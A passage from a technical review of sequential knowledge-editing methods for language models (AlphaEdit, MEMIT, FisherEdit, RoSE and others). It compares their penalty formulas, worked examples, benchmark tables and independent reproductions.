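The term ‖ΔK_p‖² gives edited facts extra protection, which C does not. After each batch, AlphaEdit adds the new keys to K_p, so the term penalizes later updates that change the outputs for those keys. AlphaEdit only has to store the sum K_pK_pᵀ, which stays the same size as C regardless of the number of edits.

A small example without the projection shows the effect. An earlier edit used the key (1, 1), and a new edit has to lower the output for (0, 1) by 0.8. With μ = 0.1 and without storing the earlier key, the update is (0, −0.73), which also lowers the output for the earlier key by 0.73. When the earlier key is stored, the update is about (0.61, −0.67), and the output for that key falls by only 0.06.

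Stored keys make it harder to change the same fact twice. If a new edit has the same key as one earlier edit and μ is very small, the layer produces only half of the new residual, because the objective penalizes moving the output as much as leaving it where it is. After two earlier edits with that key, the layer produces only a third. This could be a problem for facts that need regular updates, such as who holds an office, although later layers can supply some of the rest.

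Other editors can store keys too. Fang and colleagues include the same term in MEMIT's formula for sequential editing. The term isn't enough to prevent damage on its own, since MEMIT collapsed in the sequential experiments in *Moir* even with earlier keys in the penalty.

### The claimed gains and an independent test

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
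|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None (unedited) | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | None (unedited) | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | None (unedited) | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

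AlphaEdit's largest gains are on Llama-3, where MEMIT had largely broken down. On GPT-J, MEMIT's edits already worked, and AlphaEdit mainly improved specificity. But AlphaEdit still lowered Llama-3's specificity by more than 21 points, so it changed some of the model's other knowledge, although the idealized proof suggests it wouldn't.

Llama-3 also kept its scores on six language tasks, including sentiment analysis and MMLU, through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the other editors, the scores approached zero after about 2,000 edits.

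The paper's headline improvement of 36.7% is hard to interpret. The abstract describes it as the average gain from adding the projection to existing editors, but the introduction describes it as AlphaEdit's advantage over the best of them. Neither description matches the detailed results, where AlphaEdit beats the best competitor by 12.5% on efficacy and 16.8% on generalization.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code. After 2,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity on all three models were close to the original figures. They then continued to 10,000 edits, with these efficacy scores:

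| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

The figures in the middle column are doubtful, at least for GPT-J. If 97.8% of all 10,000 edits worked at the end, then at least 95% of the first 5,000 must have worked, although only 48.3% of them had worked earlier. Editing 5,000 other facts is unlikely to have repaired the failed edits. Suresh and Hariharan mention a possible evaluation error.

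The result for Llama-3 after 10,000 edits is easier to believe because its three scores give an overall score of about 60, close to the 61.9 that Gupta and colleagues reported for AlphaEdit in their work on norm growth. The model also lost general ability, with its MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, falling from above 0.8 to below 0.1. It also got worse at XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

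Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result is probably due to a faulty test, because even the unedited model preferred the false answers 46% of the time, compared with 8% to 22% for other models. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the researchers suggest that this distorts the edits.

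Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the quality of the generated text. The published program for generating text produced incoherent output even from unedited models. After they replaced it, the unedited models produced coherent text, but the edited ones still did not. They could not determine whether AlphaEdit or another error in the code was responsible.

### Whether the projection does the work

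AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT by adding a projection and a size penalty. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tried to separate the effects of these two additions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They first looked at P. At the default threshold, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions in a key had eigenvalues large enough to be discarded. P was therefore almost the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. The projectors for Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 were also close to the identity.

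This alone doesn't show that the projection is unimportant, since a few directions can account for most of the sampled keys' average squared length. Suppose each key has 100 entries, and C has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.005. P keeps 99 of the 100 directions, but it discards the one with the large eigenvalue, which accounts for 99.5% of the average squared length.

The editing results are better evidence. When Yang and colleagues turned off the projection and kept everything else the same, efficacy, generalization and specificity barely changed across most of the range of size penalties they tried. Changing μ had a much larger effect. With μ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the sequence and the edits failed, but with μ at about 0.001 or higher, they stayed bounded.

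Once μ is large enough to prevent this growth, its exact value matters little. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 changed AlphaEdit's average score by 0.8 points on Llama-3 and 0.4 on OLMo-3. On Qwen2.5 the scores varied by 1.6 points, although the paper reports a maximum variation of 0.8 for all three models.

Finally, the researchers lowered τ so that the projection removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. The removed directions evidently contain part of what distinguishes the edited subjects, so a stronger projection also blocks the edit.

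Experiments by Gupta and colleagues support the emphasis on update size. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, MEMIT with a norm penalty and no projection had a higher overall score than ordinary AlphaEdit.

### FisherEdit's penalty

If limiting the size of the update does most of the work, an editor could try to limit it more selectively. FisherEdit removes the projection and gives each weight its own penalty:

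‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + μ Σ_ij F_ij Δ_ij²

F_ij measures how important the weight in row i and column j is to the model's predictions. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues run the model on 1,000 MMLU questions, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight for each question, and average the squares. A weight with large gradients gets a large penalty. F is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights change. For small updates, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

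½ Σ_ij F_ij Δ_ij²

This approximation ignores interactions between weights, which would require a matrix far too large to store.

The penalty separates into rows, so the editor can solve for each row on its own. If D_i is the diagonal matrix of the importances in row i, and r_i is that row of R, then the row of the update is

δ_i = r_iKᵀ(KKᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + μD_i)⁻¹

With the key (1, 1), a residual of 1 and μ = 1, a row with importances 4 and 1 gets the update (0.11, 0.44), the same as MEMIT's with C = diag(4, 1) and λ = 1. A row with importances 1 and 4 would get (0.44, 0.11). MEMIT can't divide the update differently from row to row because it uses the same C for every row.

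The gradient for a weight at one token is the product of a key entry and a number for the output row. If the sizes of these two factors were unrelated, F_ij would be a row constant times the j-th diagonal entry of C. FisherEdit would then be close to MEMIT with only the diagonal of C, a separate preservation weight for each row, and MMLU questions instead of Wikipedia. Any further gain must come from the relationship between a key's entries and the outputs that matter for the same text.

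Yang and colleagues made 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows the ordinary average of efficacy, generalization and specificity.

| Method | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.4 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| FisherEdit | 88.8 | 79.2 | 84.1 |

Both newer methods are far ahead of MEMIT, whose score on Llama-3 is about what guessing would produce. The gap between them is small, and on Llama-3 it partly reflects the size penalty, which was 1 for AlphaEdit and 0.001 for FisherEdit. The paper's supplementary tests allow a fairer comparison, with μ = 0.001 throughout:

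| Penalty on Llama-3 8B | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 | 87.7 |
| Size, with AlphaEdit's projection | 99.9 | 90.8 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| Weighted by importance (FisherEdit) | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 | 88.8 |

FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit shrinks to 0.3 points, which is about the standard deviation across three random seeds in the main comparison. On Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3, FisherEdit stays 1.9 and 1.0 points ahead of AlphaEdit's best setting.

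The first two rows differ only in whether the editor uses the projection, and specificity is 2.7 points higher with it. This complicates the finding about the projection. Each row is a single run, but the difference suggests that the projection can improve specificity at some settings, even if the size penalty matters much more.

FisherEdit also seems to preserve general ability somewhat better. After the CounterFact edits, Llama-3 kept its performance on six tests with FisherEdit, while AlphaEdit caused noticeable drops on HumanEval and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. FisherEdit may have an advantage on the multiple-choice tests because it measures importance using MMLU questions, which are also multiple-choice, but that can't explain the result on HumanEval, which tests programming.

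FisherEdit took 18 minutes to prepare, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit. Most of AlphaEdit's time goes into computing C from 100,000 Wikipedia samples, so using fewer, as Gupta and colleagues recommend for MEMIT, would probably narrow the difference.

### Why the text behind C can still matter

The FisherEdit ablation seems to conflict with the results in *Moir*, where computing C from the model's own text instead of Wikipedia raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score after 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits from almost zero to more than 56%. AlphaEdit uses C only to compute the projection P, so if the projection had no effect, changing the text could not have had one either.

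| | Projection turned off | Text behind C changed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Yang and colleagues | *Moir* |
| Models | Llama-3 8B | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B |
| Edits | about 1,000, in batches of 100 | up to 5,000 in sequence or 20,000 in one batch |
| Threshold τ | the default | chosen for each model from 0.02, 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0005 |
| Measures | edit scores | edit scores and general ability |

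The choice of model may explain much of the difference between the two papers' results. In *Moir*, only Qwen3 benefited greatly from the new text. On Llama 3.1, the closest match to the model used in the ablation, the choice of text made little difference to the GSM8K score after sequential edits. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other on Llama models, though *Moir* compared two projections and didn't test editing without one.

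The thresholds may matter too. Three of the four options in *Moir* are below the usual 0.01, so they would remove more directions. Yang and colleagues found that lowering the threshold strengthens the projection and makes the edits less effective, and many of the AlphaEdit batch edits in *Moir* did fail.

The measures also differ. Specificity on CounterFact tests facts about people and places, and an edit could leave those facts intact while changing how the layer responds to mathematical text. Yang and colleagues compared complete editors when they tested general ability, so those tests don't show what the projection contributes.

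The ablation supports only the conclusion that the default projection adds little to Llama-3's edit scores after about 1,000 edits. The *Moir* results show that the choice of directions can greatly affect Qwen3's math performance after thousands of edits. A direct test would be to turn off the projection in Qwen3 and measure GSM8K accuracy at several thresholds.

Another result from Fang and colleagues suggests that the projection matters. When they computed C from a tenth of the usual text, AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama-3 fell from 67.9% to 56.1%, while efficacy fell by less than four points. The drop in specificity is surprising because a tenth of the text still contains millions of keys and should give nearly the same average. Several scores for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are also identical to two decimal places at a tenth and a fifth of the text, which suggests a copying error in the table.

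### The case against weighting by C

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* argues that C can make edits worse by making them sensitive to wording. The paper studies several edits to one subject, made with MEMIT-Merge, which computes a single target for all of them. The edited models answered well when a prompt had the same form as the edit, such as "The CEO of Apple is", but often failed when the same question was phrased as an instruction.

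The new wording changes the subject's key slightly. If C is diag(4, 0.01), the edited key is (1, 1) and λ = 1, MEMIT's update is about (0.002, 0.988), which relies almost entirely on the second entry. If an instruction then changes the key to (1, 0.7), the edit loses 30% of its effect. Replacing C with the identity matrix gives an update of (0.33, 0.33), and the same change in the key reduces the effect by only 15%.

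The advantage depends on which entry changes. If the instruction changes the key to (0.7, 1) instead, the edit made with C loses less than 0.1% of its effect, while the one made with the identity still loses 15%. C is harmful in this way only if rewording tends to shift keys in directions that are rare in the sample.

The paper's proof doesn't establish this. It assumes that KᵀC⁻¹d is close to zero, where d is the change in the key. But MEMIT's change to the output for d is

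Δd = R(λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹d

which would then also be close to zero, so rewording would have almost no effect on the edit.

The measurements are more convincing. For 200 samples on Qwen2.5-7B, rewording moved the edit's contribution to the layer's output by an average distance of 26.1 with C and 17.4 with the identity. The researchers also measured how much random noise they could add to the target before the model stopped reliably giving the right answer. This limit averaged 92.9 for a single edit and 23.3 for several edits to one subject. Only the movement with C exceeded the lower limit. On Llama 3.1, using the identity reduced the movement from 2.6 to 2.2, which was still above the limit of 1.7.

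The paper's editing method, RoSE, therefore replaces C with the identity and searches for targets using eight wordings of each fact. On questions phrased as instructions, RoSE raised efficacy on Qwen2.5-7B from 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge to 86.7%, and success on paraphrases from 52.8% to 63.8%. Specificity was almost unchanged (63.3% compared with 63.8%). Removing either change made the results worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from the additional wordings.

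According to the paper, C is unnecessary for protecting other subjects because the keys of different subjects are already almost orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B. The keys of similar subjects are less so. The cosine between the keys for iPhone 11 and iPhone 16 was about 0.5, and editing who released the iPhone 16 also changed the answer for the iPhone 11 with both RoSE and MEMIT-Merge.

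If the identity replaces C, MEMIT's formula becomes the size-only penalty in Yang and colleagues' comparison, except for the stored keys. Both papers thus find that an editor can get good edit scores without a sample of ordinary text. Neither tests this version on mathematics or coding after thousands of edits, where the *Moir* results suggest the choice of directions may matter most. Small overlaps between keys could also add up over that many edits.

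### Limits on stretching and curvature

PRUNE limits the condition number of the edited matrix, which measures how unevenly the matrix stretches vectors. For example, the matrix diag(2, 1) has a condition number of 2, but adding 18 to its first entry raises this to 20. Small differences between keys along the first coordinate would then change the output ten times as much. PRUNE limits this stretching without identifying which knowledge to protect.

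In Fang and colleagues' experiments, PRUNE did little better than MEMIT on Llama-3, with 68.3% efficacy and 49.8% specificity. These results may not be a fair test of PRUNE, because the original code wasn't public and they wrote their own version.

CrispEdit (Yang et al., 2026) uses a projection like AlphaEdit's but chooses the directions by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's loss rises when the weights change. It estimates the curvature from the matrix C and a similar average computed from the gradients at the layer's output. AlphaEdit blocks changes along a common key direction for every output, but CrispEdit can allow a change there if the affected output direction has little influence on the loss.

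Yang and colleagues argue that such a hard limit can also remove directions an edit needs. They don't test CrispEdit, so their results cannot show whether FisherEdit's softer penalty works better.

Most of the gains reported for these methods were measured by the researchers who developed them, and the scores of competing methods vary widely between papers. RECT, which keeps only the largest relative changes in an update, had an efficacy of 66.1% on Llama-3 after 2,000 edits in tests by Fang and colleagues, but 33.9% after 975 edits in tests by Yang and colleagues. That difference is many times larger than FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT in sequential editing has stronger support, because groups promoting rival methods have also found it.
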